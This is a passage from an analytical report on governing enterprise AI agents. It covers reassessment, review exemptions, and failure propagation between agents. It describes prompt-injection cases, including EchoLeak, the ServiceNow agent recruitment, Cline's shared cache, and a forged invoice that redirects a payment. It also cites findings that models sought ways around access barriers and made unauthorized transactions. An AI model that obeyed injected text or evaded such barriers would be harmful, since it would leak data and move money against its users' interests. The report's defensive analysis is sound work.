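Narayanan and Nagaraj propose keeping an inventory that stores a hash of each agent's instructions, a short code calculated from the text, so that changes can be detected. The company could also use these hashes to find copies of an agent, because identical instructions produce identical hashes, though it would miss any copy with even one word changed. If it found fifty copies, it could promote a single maintained version and ask everyone to switch to it.

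### Answers forwarded to customers

An employee might ask a personal agent questions about a product and paste its answers into emails to customers. The agent's tools and data haven't changed, and its settings still show only one user. Yet its mistakes can now reach customers, just as a public chatbot's could.

How much this matters depends on what the employee does before sending the agent's replies. If she knows the product and checks every reply, the agent is a drafting aid and probably doesn't need a higher tier. If she forwards fifty replies a day unread, the recipients have little more protection than they would with a public chatbot. No sharing limit can distinguish between these cases, so the company would have to ask her whether she regularly sends the agent's answers to people outside the company without checking them.

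### When to reassess an agent

A company could review every agent on a fixed schedule. A good reviewer can catch almost any kind of change, including ones nobody thought to list, but may catch it late. If changes happen at random times and reviews are annual, a change will wait six months on average for review. Quarterly reviews reduce the average wait to about six weeks but require four times as many reviews.

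Liu and colleagues instead ask users to reassess an agent when its capabilities, tools or deployment context change, and also mention new integrations and changes in data access. This is faster than waiting for a scheduled review if someone notices the change and reports it. They acknowledge that their framework gives a static snapshot and may miss gradual drift. The framework is also little help when the model changes, because none of its twelve dimensions covers the model. An assessor could repeat the assessment after a model update and get the same scores.

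Narayanan and Nagaraj are much stricter about model updates. Their software regularly checks with the provider for a new version and immediately suspends any affected agent. The agent can return only after passing its tests again, and no agent in the highest or middle tier can get a waiver. Changing an agent's instructions also suspends it, because the hash no longer matches the approved one.

They also propose a way to detect changes that nobody has declared. Software converts the agent's written reasoning into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that it can compare them. It averages the vectors from approved test runs to get a baseline, g, and those from recent use to get p. The difference between them is:

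D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| |p|)

D is zero when g and p point in the same direction. When D exceeds a threshold, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning. The software quarantines the agent if D exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or stays above the threshold for too long.

In a simulation of 17 agents, this method flagged all seven whose reasoning had been altered and none of the other ten. This is weak evidence that the method would catch changes in real agents, because the simulation used artificial vectors and large alterations and didn't run a language model. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

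False alarms could be a serious problem for a large company. The suggested threshold for the lowest tier would flag 10% of unchanged agents at each check, so a company with 10,000 personal agents would get about 1,000 false alarms per check.

| Change | Annual review | ARC's triggers | Narayanan and Nagaraj |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eleventh viewer joins | Up to a year late | If someone reports a new deployment context | No direct trigger |
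| The maker adds a tool | Up to a year late | If someone reports it | Software finds it in the agent's configuration |
| Payroll data appears in a folder the agent reads | If the reviewer checks the folder | If someone notices | No direct trigger |
| The provider updates the model | Up to a year late | Reassessment gives the same scores | Immediate suspension |
| Fifty employees copy the agent | If the reviewer compares agents | No single agent has changed | Matching hashes could reveal it |
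| An employee forwards answers to customers | If the reviewer asks | If the employee reports a new deployment context | No direct trigger |

Immediate suspension makes sense for an agent that can move money, but it would be excessive for one that summarizes its maker's notes. It could also stop hundreds of agents on the same day if they all used the same model. If a provider keeps the old version available for a while, a company could test its agents on the new one and switch each over when it passes. Waivers for the lowest tier would also reduce the disruption, but Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula can put the expenses agent in that tier, so any waiver should exclude agents with tools whose actions can't be undone.

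A company with thousands of agents could use software to detect new viewers, tools, credentials and model versions, and send only the riskier changes to a reviewer. Owners would then only need to answer a few questions each year about what the software can't detect, such as who receives the agent's answers and whether anyone still checks them.

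## Should personal agents be exempt from review?

Even a few questions a year may seem excessive for an agent that only its maker uses. Microsoft's matrix for its own staff already requires no review of agents built in SharePoint, and a company could go further and exempt every personal agent. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A personal agent can do only what its user may already do.
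2. Its user watches it work.
3. If it goes wrong, the harm stays with that user.
4. Reviewing every agent would cost more than it saved, and would push staff towards unapproved tools.

The argument shows that a person needn't examine every personal agent, but it is much weaker support for exempting those agents from all controls.

### Doing only what the user may do

Microsoft tells its customers that agents "don't create permission problems—they expose them". If carelessly set permissions let an employee open the payroll folder, her agent can open it too, but the mistake predates the agent. On this view, the company should fix its permissions and leave the agent alone.

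That is a fair description of access when an agent uses its user's credentials, but not when a shared agent runs on maker credentials or an agent finds a stray key, as the coding agent at PocketOS did. Even when the description is accurate, it leaves out how likely anyone is to use the access. An employee who can open 40,000 files may open a few dozen in a month and never come across the payroll. Her agent can search all of them in minutes and quote a colleague's salary in a summary. Companies with untidy permissions have been relying on staff not having the time or curiosity to look through everything they can open, and agents remove that protection. Microsoft acknowledges that agents expose these problems faster, but the speed is a large part of the added risk.

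The premise also confuses what an employee's account allows with what her employer allows. Most accounts would let an employee email a customer list to a competitor, but few employees do it, because they know they shouldn't. An agent with the same account may have worse judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which models did simulated office tasks in email, messaging, project management and sales software. Ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files made mistakes likely, although every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harmful outcome 18.8% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 3.4% of the time. For unauthorized transactions, the rates were 38.0% and 6.8%.

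OpenAI also tested how its models responded to barriers such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in an ordinary office. But they do show that two agents with identical permissions can carry very different risks.

### EchoLeak

Prompt injection is a more serious problem for the premise, because it lets an outsider use the user's access. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an attacker could have stolen an organization's data by sending an email, without the recipient doing anything. The data at risk potentially included everything Copilot could reach, such as chat histories, OneDrive documents, SharePoint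 content and Teams conversations.

Aim Security's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said Copilot's default configuration had left most organizations at risk until shortly before the disclosure, but that there was no evidence anyone had attacked a customer this way. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

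EchoLeak would have been dangerous even if each employee's Copilot had read only documents that employee was allowed to see, because an attacker without that permission could still have received them.

Still, EchoLeak is a poor argument for reviewing personal agents one at a time. The flaw was in Microsoft's product, so a reviewer who examined one employee's settings would probably have found nothing wrong. Limiting the data Copilot could reach or fixing the flaw faster could have reduced the danger. A company controls what Copilot can reach through its permissions, so Microsoft's advice to tidy them up is good, even though the reason Microsoft gives is incomplete.

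### How often prompt injection works now

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results from a Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan collects attacks from its public competitions and keeps those that work against several models. The attacks try to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data or moving money. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks, so small differences between their figures mean little.

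| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

In Anthropic's comparison, most models from other developers had rates between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's rate is higher than the 2.0% The Decoder reported earlier, probably because the newer results cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Both developers have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). A company should look up the rate for the model its agents use, since the rates in the table differ by a factor of 27.

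Attackers succeed far more often when they can practice on their target. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then let it attempt each one 200 times. It succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios at least once. When Anthropic switched on a filter for injected instructions, the success rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast, because real attackers seldom know the details of an agent's setup and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That seems reasonable for a stranger sending email, but it is less reassuring for a former employee who knows how the company's agents work.

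All the successful attacks in that test went through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Fable 5.1's safety filter passed about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company that approves agents based on their model should therefore check which other models may answer in that model's place.

Checks outside the model can help a great deal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test commissioned by Anthropic from Trajectory Labs, in which testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate classifier checks the agent's actions before they run. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Sol had full access and 5.83% when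 OpenAI's automated reviewer was on.

The comparison between the two companies needs some caution because Anthropic paid for the test, the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time the results came out. The improvement from 19.03% to 5.83% is more informative for a company choosing its controls, because the model was the same in both cases. The perfect score also has a margin of error. By a common rule of thumb, zero failures in n independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n. Ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, so n is closer to 72 than to 720, and the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 4%.

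### Whether the user is watching

Many personal agents have nobody watching them because they run on a schedule. Others stop and ask their user for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default* reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of all requests. The increase from 93% could mean that users had grown less careful, or that the agent had become better at proposing sensible actions. To find out which, somebody has to give users a request they ought to refuse.

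Anthropic did this with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved. Using both checks would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone.

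The testers may have been less careful than ordinary employees, because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. On the other hand, knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. But even if real employees caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half.

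Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with the experiment, though it is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much worse than average.

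These results are discouraging for the expenses agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, reviewers had to block about 92% of catastrophic actions to bring even the minimum expected shortfall within the company's limit, and neither the testers nor auto mode reached that rate. The separate path for payments remains the better protection. Approving a payment may be easier than judging a line of code, because the request can show the supplier's name and the amount, but a well-forged invoice would also have a plausible name and amount.

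### Asking less often

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks about something larger. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they at least show that the user has read the plan.

OpenAI has tried telling its models when they must stop and ask, for example before making purchases or sending certain messages. In the simulated office tasks, this policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and its overall rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate was already low and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of leaking data didn't improve. Because the tasks were simulated, these figures measure how well the models chose when to ask, not how carefully an employee would read the question.

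Automated checks also miss dangerous actions. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

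A company could combine the two by having software check routine actions and a person review only the few that can't be undone. It shouldn't count a personal agent as supervised just because the agent asks for permission.

### Whether harm stays with the user

An agent that works for one person can easily damage things that belong to others. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an employee told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computing cluster. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have been a colleague's. In a later case at the company, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand groups of software containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic says auto mode caught the commands before they ran.

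These employees had access to powerful shared systems, and a marketing employee's agent couldn't have done what they did. The premise is more plausible for an agent that reads its user's notes and shows her the answer. Even then, it holds only if the notes contain nobody else's information, and most people's notes and mailboxes do.

If a company has thousands of personal agents, many of them will probably use the same model on the same platform. A single email could then hijack many of them, as with the fifty copies of one agent. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes.

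Suppose an attacker sends one email to 10,000 employees whose agents all use the same model, and the attack has a 0.1% chance of working, the average success rate for a single attempt against Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's benchmark. If the agents responded independently, about ten would follow the attacker's instructions, and the chance of all 10,000 resisting would be around 1 in 22,000. If they always responded identically, there would be a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 followed the instructions, and otherwise none would.

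Both cases average ten compromised agents, but their worst outcomes are very different. Security staff can investigate ten mailboxes in a day, but 10,000 compromised mailboxes would be a crisis for the whole company. Real agents fall between these extremes because their mailboxes and instructions differ and models vary in their responses. Reviewing a single agent would not show where they fall, and a company that added up 10,000 low risk scores would miss the danger.

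A shared platform also makes flaws easier to fix. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every customer at once because Copilot ran on its servers. If each employee had built an assistant with separate software, the same flaw might not have affected them all, but someone would have had to find and repair each affected copy. A shared platform is probably the better choice for most companies, provided that an administrator can quickly switch off every agent that uses a faulty model or connection.

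### What a review costs and saves

The time required is a strong argument against reviewing every personal agent. If each review took an hour, a company with 10,000 agents would need 10,000 hours, or about six people working full time for a year. They would also have to repeat much of the work whenever agents changed. After approving many harmless agents, reviewers might also fail to notice a dangerous one, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

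Whether a review is worth its cost depends on the agent. Suppose a review costs $100 and halves the harm an agent is expected to cause. It pays for itself only if the expected harm is more than $200. An agent that summarizes notes might have a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 leak, so its expected harm is $5. An agent with a payment tool might have a 1-in-100 chance of losing $50,000, so its expected harm is $500 and the review would prevent $250 of that harm. The probabilities are invented, but the same rule would make sense for both agents only if their risks were much closer.

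This calculation treats each agent's failure as a separate event, so it leaves out the simultaneous failures that a shared model makes possible. But more individual reviews wouldn't prevent those failures, and omitting them therefore doesn't weaken the case against reviewing the note summarizer.

### Gartner's position

The research firm Gartner takes a similar view of uniform rules. In its May 2026 announcement, *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents*, analyst Shiva Varma argues that companies treat agents as either locked down or fully trusted. Excessive limits on simple agents slow work and encourage employees to build their own out of sight, while weak limits on autonomous agents expose the company to serious failures. Varma told CIO Dive that many organizations have either no governance for agents or one policy for all of them.

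Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps that they discover only after incidents. The announcement gives no sample or method for this forecast. The forecast counts enterprises rather than agents, so a company that demoted one agent out of five hundred after a single incident would seem to qualify, even though its decision might be a sign of good governance. Since the forecast concerns autonomous agents, it is not evidence for exempting simple ones.

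Gartner's advice goes against a full exemption. Its least demanding level covers agents that only read from defined sources and show their output only to the person who asked. Even these need limits on data access, user authentication, usage logs, and basic functional and security tests. An agent that acts after human approval also needs strong security testing, a record of approvals, and an incident response plan. The expenses agent would belong at this level while it had only one user. Varma warns that approvals can deteriorate under time pressure and create "a false sense of safety", which fits Anthropic's results.

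### Whether strict rules drive staff to unapproved tools

Microsoft and Gartner both say that excessive restrictions lead to shadow IT, meaning software that employees use without the company's approval. The claim is plausible, but neither supports it with data in these publications.

Anthropic does have telemetry on something related: how Claude Code users avoid permission requests.

| What users did | Share |
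|---|---|
| Wrote a rule letting some shell commands run without a request | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Used the mode that bypasses permissions, or chose "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Began with permission checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

The first figure is from June 2026 and was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission requests were tiring its engineers and pushing them towards bypassing the checks entirely.

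This is good evidence that people remove a control that keeps interrupting them. It is only indirect evidence about shadow IT, because these users stayed in the same product and changed its settings. Some may have had good reasons to switch off the checks, such as working in an isolated environment where the agent could do no damage. A few heavy users could account for many of the sessions. The data also doesn't compare companies with strict and lenient rules, so it can't show how many people would have behaved differently under another policy.

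A survey of unapproved AI use would also be hard to interpret because each company's rules determine what counts as unapproved. Suppose half the staff at each of two companies use an outside chatbot. The survey would find 50% unapproved use at the company that forbids the chatbot and none at the company that permits it, even though the rule had changed nobody's behavior. Outside use could also lead to stricter rules, if a company tightened them after discovering that staff were already using outside tools.

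A better study would introduce a new review requirement to departments at different times, in random order. It would count each department's visits to outside AI services from company devices, whether or not the rules allowed them. If visits rose soon after a department got the requirement and stayed level in departments still without it, the requirement probably caused the increase. The study would still miss employees who switched to their own phones, and they might be the most determined to avoid the requirement.

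Even if strict reviews drive people away, this is an argument only against controls that cause delays and interruptions. Few employees would leave an approved tool because it automatically added their agent to a list. Microsoft objects to constraints without alternatives, and its lowest recommended tier still limits data and sharing.

### A minimum standard for every agent

Instead of exempting personal agents, a company could require five controls for all of them and keep human review for agents that need more.

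| Control | With a full exemption | With the minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company may not know that the agent exists | Software records its owner, model, tools and data sources |
| User credentials | The agent may keep its maker's access after she shares it | The agent has only the access of the person using it |
| Restricted tools | The maker can connect anything her account allows | Tools that take irreversible actions or send data outside need a review |
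| Logging | Investigators depend on the maker's memory | Software records each tool the agent uses |
| Shutdown switch | Someone has to contact every maker | An administrator can stop one agent, or all those that share a model or connection |

Restricting tools probably prevents the most harm, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bad request. Anthropic considers any agent exposed to prompt injection if it can both read private data and act on its user's behalf. A company could apply this to its lowest tier by letting an agent read its user's private files or send things to outsiders, but not both. This rule wouldn't have fully protected against EchoLeak, which was a flaw in the product itself, but it would remove the most obvious route for stolen data.

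Registration and the shutdown switch matter most when one flaw affects thousands of agents. If a provider announces a problem with a connector on a Friday afternoon, a company with a register can find and suspend the affected agents before the weekend. A company that fully exempted personal agents would have to email all its staff and rely on them to remember what they had built. It would also need logs to find out whether anyone had exploited the flaw in the meantime.

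Requiring user credentials would stop agents that run overnight. A company could therefore allow stored maker credentials for private, read-only agents and automatically revoke them as soon as the maker shares the agent.

Employees may use personal agents to draft a complaint about a manager or understand a letter from their doctor. If their employer kept every word, they would have reason to switch to a different agent, a risk that supporters of logging tend to overlook. Investigators could answer most questions after an incident from a record of which tools the agent used and when. The company could keep the conversations themselves for a shorter time and let only a few investigators open them.

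Gartner's basic tests would be a useful addition. A company could run them once on each template and each model and apply the results to all the agents that use them, rather than test every agent, which would bring back the burden of universal review. This would also focus testing on faults that agents share.

The controls must be impossible for makers to remove, given how many Claude Code users switched off theirs. Auto mode shows one way to do this. While on, it ignores any user's rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, and an administrator can lock the mode for a whole organization. According to Anthropic, Garner Health, a US health care company, made it the default for all 550 of its employees through one central setting.

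Such checks must also interrupt people rarely, or they will cause the frustration they were meant to avoid. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that took 250 actions a day would be wrongly blocked about once a day. The agent would usually find another way to do the task, so the employee might not notice.

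Under this standard, the note summarizer could start work without review. The expenses agent would need a review before its first payment, even if it had only one user. The recruiter's agent would pass all five controls, so the registration form would also need the question about decisions that affect people who don't use the agent, and a yes would have to trigger a review.

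## How a failure spreads from a low-tier agent to others

The case for letting the note summarizer skip review fails if another agent acts on its summaries. A tier describes a single agent, but some of the risk comes from the connections between agents.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, give the example of several customer service agents that each issue a credit to the same customer. Each credit is within the issuing agent's limit, but the total exceeds the company's cap. Suppose the cap is $100 and five agents can each give $50. An assessor who examined only one agent would find a maximum loss of $50, yet the customer could receive $250 without any agent breaking its rules.

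### Requests, outputs and shared resources

A weak agent can cause harm by asking a stronger one to act. Computer scientists call the stronger one a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The problem is older than AI agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an Android app that lacks permission to see a phone's location but gets the location through the system settings app.

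*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out that the user had authorized it only to read. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment system can verify which agent is calling, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

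A weak agent's output can also become a stronger agent's input without any request. If the note summarizer records a price of $1,090 as $1,900, an agent that drafts purchase orders may use the wrong figure. Such errors can go unnoticed for several steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and the error then led to a wrong action. In one subset, misread information traveled a median of 8.5 steps and invented facts 5, but only ten runs involved misread information. Because all 95 runs failed, the figures don't measure how often a later agent catches an error.

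Agents that never communicate can still affect each other through shared memory, files or credentials. Willison (2026) describes such a case at Cline, an AI coding tool. The automated process that sorted incoming bug reports shared a file cache with the process that published new versions. A prompt injection against the bug sorter could therefore reach the publishing process and steal its credentials. An attacker published an unauthorized version of Cline, though it only installed OpenClaw. The publishing process was ordinary automation, so a company that listed only its agents would have missed the connection.

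### ServiceNow's ticket-sorting agent

The clearest documented case of a weak agent enlisting stronger ones involves agents in ServiceNow, a system for IT requests. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed that someone with very limited access could put instructions in a support ticket and wait for a more privileged employee to have an agent process it (The Hacker News, November 2025). The agent's job was only to categorize tickets, but it could recruit another agent that could read and change records.

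According to AppOmni, this could expose confidential records, alter data and give a user administrator rights, even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. By default, ServiceNow put agents published to the same channel in one team and let them find each other. ServiceNow told Costello this behavior was intended, and it updated its documentation. AppOmni has a commercial interest because it sells software that detects such behavior, but in its reply ServiceNow didn't dispute what happened. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents, classifies the finding as risk research, not an incident.

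ServiceNow has a point, since customers could change the settings. But an assessor who looked at the ticket sorter's own tools would have found little to worry about. Running the agents with a user's credentials didn't help either, because they had the permissions of the employee who started the task, an administrator in Costello's test, rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket.

Costello recommends requiring approval for powerful tools and dividing agents into teams that each do one job. Separate teams seem more dependable than approval, because few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

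### Narayanan and Nagaraj's dependency graph

A company could look for such connections before anything goes wrong. Narayanan and Nagaraj represent an organization's agents as a graph, where each node is an agent with a risk score, a tier and a status. An arrow runs from agent A to agent B if B uses A's output or calls A as a tool. Any agent reachable by following arrows from A is downstream of A.

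The arrows can't form a loop. When two agents work in a loop, such as when one drafts and the other criticizes, the graph contains a separate copy of each agent for every round, up to a fixed maximum, so the arrows always run from earlier rounds to later ones.

An agent that fails its own test has the status "failed". An agent that passes is "blocked" if any agent upstream of it is failed or blocked, and otherwise it may run. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that, among agents that pass their own tests, this rule blocks exactly those downstream of a failure. The proof has two parts:

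1. If a failed agent is anywhere upstream of an agent, the rule blocks that agent immediately.
2. If an agent is blocked, some agent upstream of it is failed or blocked. If that one is failed, the search is over. If it is blocked, there must be another failed or blocked agent further upstream. The search can't go on forever, because the graph is finite and has no loops. It can't stop at a blocked agent, because every blocked agent has another one behind it. It must therefore end at a failed agent.

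The proof is correct about the rule, but it doesn't show how harm spreads in practice. A real error may stop at an agent that rejects bad input, or spread through a connection missing from the diagram.

The software also measures how deeply each agent is involved in a failure. It adds 15 points to the agent's risk score for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one. These points help investigators set priorities but don't determine which agents stop. If they did, an agent with a high enough risk score could stay stopped permanently, even if nothing was wrong upstream.

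*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines the results to predict how strongly errors will spread. A company could use such measurements to decide which downstream agents to block after a failure, rather than blocking them all. A report-writing agent could keep running if it reliably rejects bad data, but blocking is still the safer choice for an agent that makes payments.

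### One failure among 17 agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the rule on an invented bank with 17 agents and 15 connections between them. They made the agent that executes trades, one of four in the highest tier, fail its test. The rule blocked the two agents that used that agent's output directly and four more that depended on it indirectly. The other ten kept running, including the three remaining highest-tier agents.

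This confirms that the software applies the rule correctly, but it doesn't test whether a failure can spread upward from the lowest tier. In the full inventory, no lowest-tier agent is upstream of any other agent, so if any of the seven lowest-tier agents failed, the rule would block nothing. Seven arrows run from the highest tier to the middle, one connects two middle-tier agents, and seven run from the middle tier to the lowest.

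Some of the arrows look odd given what the agents do. For example, one lowest-tier agent retrieves internal data, so one would expect it to supply data to others, but it is downstream of the agent that monitors position limits. If that arrow were reversed, a failure of the retrieval agent would block three agents, two of them in the middle tier.

### An invoice reader upstream of payments

Suppose the expenses agent becomes part of a chain of four agents.

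| Agent | Tier | Gets its input from | Blocked if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader, which copies details from emails into a spreadsheet | Lowest | Incoming email | The other three |
| Order matcher, which compares amounts with purchase orders | Middle | Invoice reader | Expenses agent and cash forecaster |
| Expenses agent, which pays matched invoices | Highest | Order matcher | Cash forecaster |
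| Cash forecaster, which updates a weekly report | Lowest | Expenses agent | None |

A criminal emails an invoice with hidden text that makes the invoice reader record the criminal's bank account for a genuine supplier. The order matcher confirms the amount, and the expenses agent pays the criminal. Passing every prompt injection test wouldn't have helped the expenses agent, because it received only an ordinary-looking row in a spreadsheet.

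If the invoice reader failed a test, the blocking rule would stop the other three agents. But in Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, lowest-tier agents are tested only on their output distribution, which one altered bank account would hardly change. Under the recommended settings, software compares an agent's instructions with the approved version on every run for the highest tier, but only weekly for the lowest.

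Reviews of suspicious behavior are slower too. When a lowest-tier agent's reasoning drifts moderately from its baseline, reviewers have 14 days to resolve the matter, compared with 2 days for the highest tier. Downstream agents keep running in the meantime, so the expenses agent could spend two weeks making payments based on the work of an agent already under suspicion.

The graph would also miss what happened in the ServiceNow test. It places a called agent upstream of its caller, so the arrow would run from the stronger agent to the ticket sorter. If the ticket sorter failed, the stronger agent would keep running. A company could fix this by treating the request as an output and adding an arrow from the ticket sorter to the stronger agent. The two arrows would form a loop, which the company could remove by making a copy of each agent for every round.

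Shared files are harder to capture because the software relies on the dependencies declared in each agent's configuration. A company could add folders, caches and memory stores to the graph as nodes, with an arrow from each agent that can write to them and an arrow to each agent that reads them.

### Biba's rule

The invoice reader breaks a rule from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by Ken Biba for the US Air Force. The report assigns an integrity level to every program and every item of data. For data, the level depends on how much damage an unauthorized change could do. The report offers several policies for keeping less trusted material from corrupting anything more trusted.

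| Policy | Reading less trusted data | Changing more trusted data or calling a more trusted program |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Low-water mark | Allowed, but the program drops to the data's level | Forbidden |
| Ring | Allowed | Forbidden |

Under the strict and low-water mark policies, no chain of programs can carry information to a higher level. With the low-water mark, a program can't rank above anything it has read and can write only at its own level or below, so each item in the chain ranks no higher than the one before it. The ring policy lacks this guarantee because it relies on each program to check what it reads. It suits agents poorly because a language model can't reliably tell data from instructions. However, its ban on calling more trusted programs would have stopped the ticket sorter from recruiting a stronger agent.

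According to Young's *Modeling Integrity*, only the strict policy had much lasting influence. Applied literally, it would stop the expenses agent from using anything from a supplier's email, which would make the agent useless for paying invoices. The low-water mark policy would let the agent read the invoice but not pay it. MITRE admits that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs and recover only by restarting. This matters less for agents, since software can start a new one for each task.

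Recent work on agents has revived the low-water mark. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lowers a model's privileges to those of the source whenever the model reads untrusted data, much like the rule David C cited. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Biba's model in the same way. *ClawMMU* (2026) extends the idea to memory, so a summary has no more authority than the least trusted item that went into it. Without that rule, text from a stranger's email could gain authority when an agent summarized it.

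It is hard to work out what influenced an agent. *Conflux* (2026) defines an action as escalating privilege if anyone who influenced it lacked the authority for it. By that definition, the copying in the ServiceNow test was an escalation, because the ticket's author had no right to see the records. But *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) argues that conventional methods of tracking untrusted data fail inside language models. A model can reword the data, let it affect a decision without repeating it, or store it in memory for a later session.

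A cautious company could assume that everything an agent has read influences everything it writes. One stranger's email would then lower the level of all the agent's later output in that session, and of every agent that used that output. MITRE foresaw a similar problem in a variant of its policy that lowers the level of data as well as programs. Careless use of that variant would eventually reduce everything to the lowest level.

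Agents therefore need a safe way to raise the integrity level of information. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) permits this when at least two independent parties corroborate the information. For payments, a simpler option is for the expenses agent to accept only an order number from the invoice reader and look up the amount and bank account in the company's own records. A forged invoice might still cause an early payment to a genuine supplier, but it couldn't redirect the money. Biba's rule seems most useful for agents when applied this way, to limit what untrusted text can determine.

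### Microsoft's administrative tiers

While Biba's rule protects trusted programs from bad data, Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* keeps powerful credentials off less secure machines. Domain administrators, who control a company's central identity system, can't log on to its servers or ordinary workstations, and server administrators can't log on to workstations. If an administrator logged on to a receptionist's computer that an attacker had taken over, the attacker might be able to steal the administrator's credentials.

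Microsoft now intends this model only for isolated environments. Its successor, *Design an enterprise access architecture*, has the same purpose but also covers cloud services and AI agents.

The principle also applies to stored credentials. A company shouldn't keep the key to a live database in a file that a lowest-tier agent can open, as PocketOS discovered. Agents in different tiers also shouldn't share a cache or a login.

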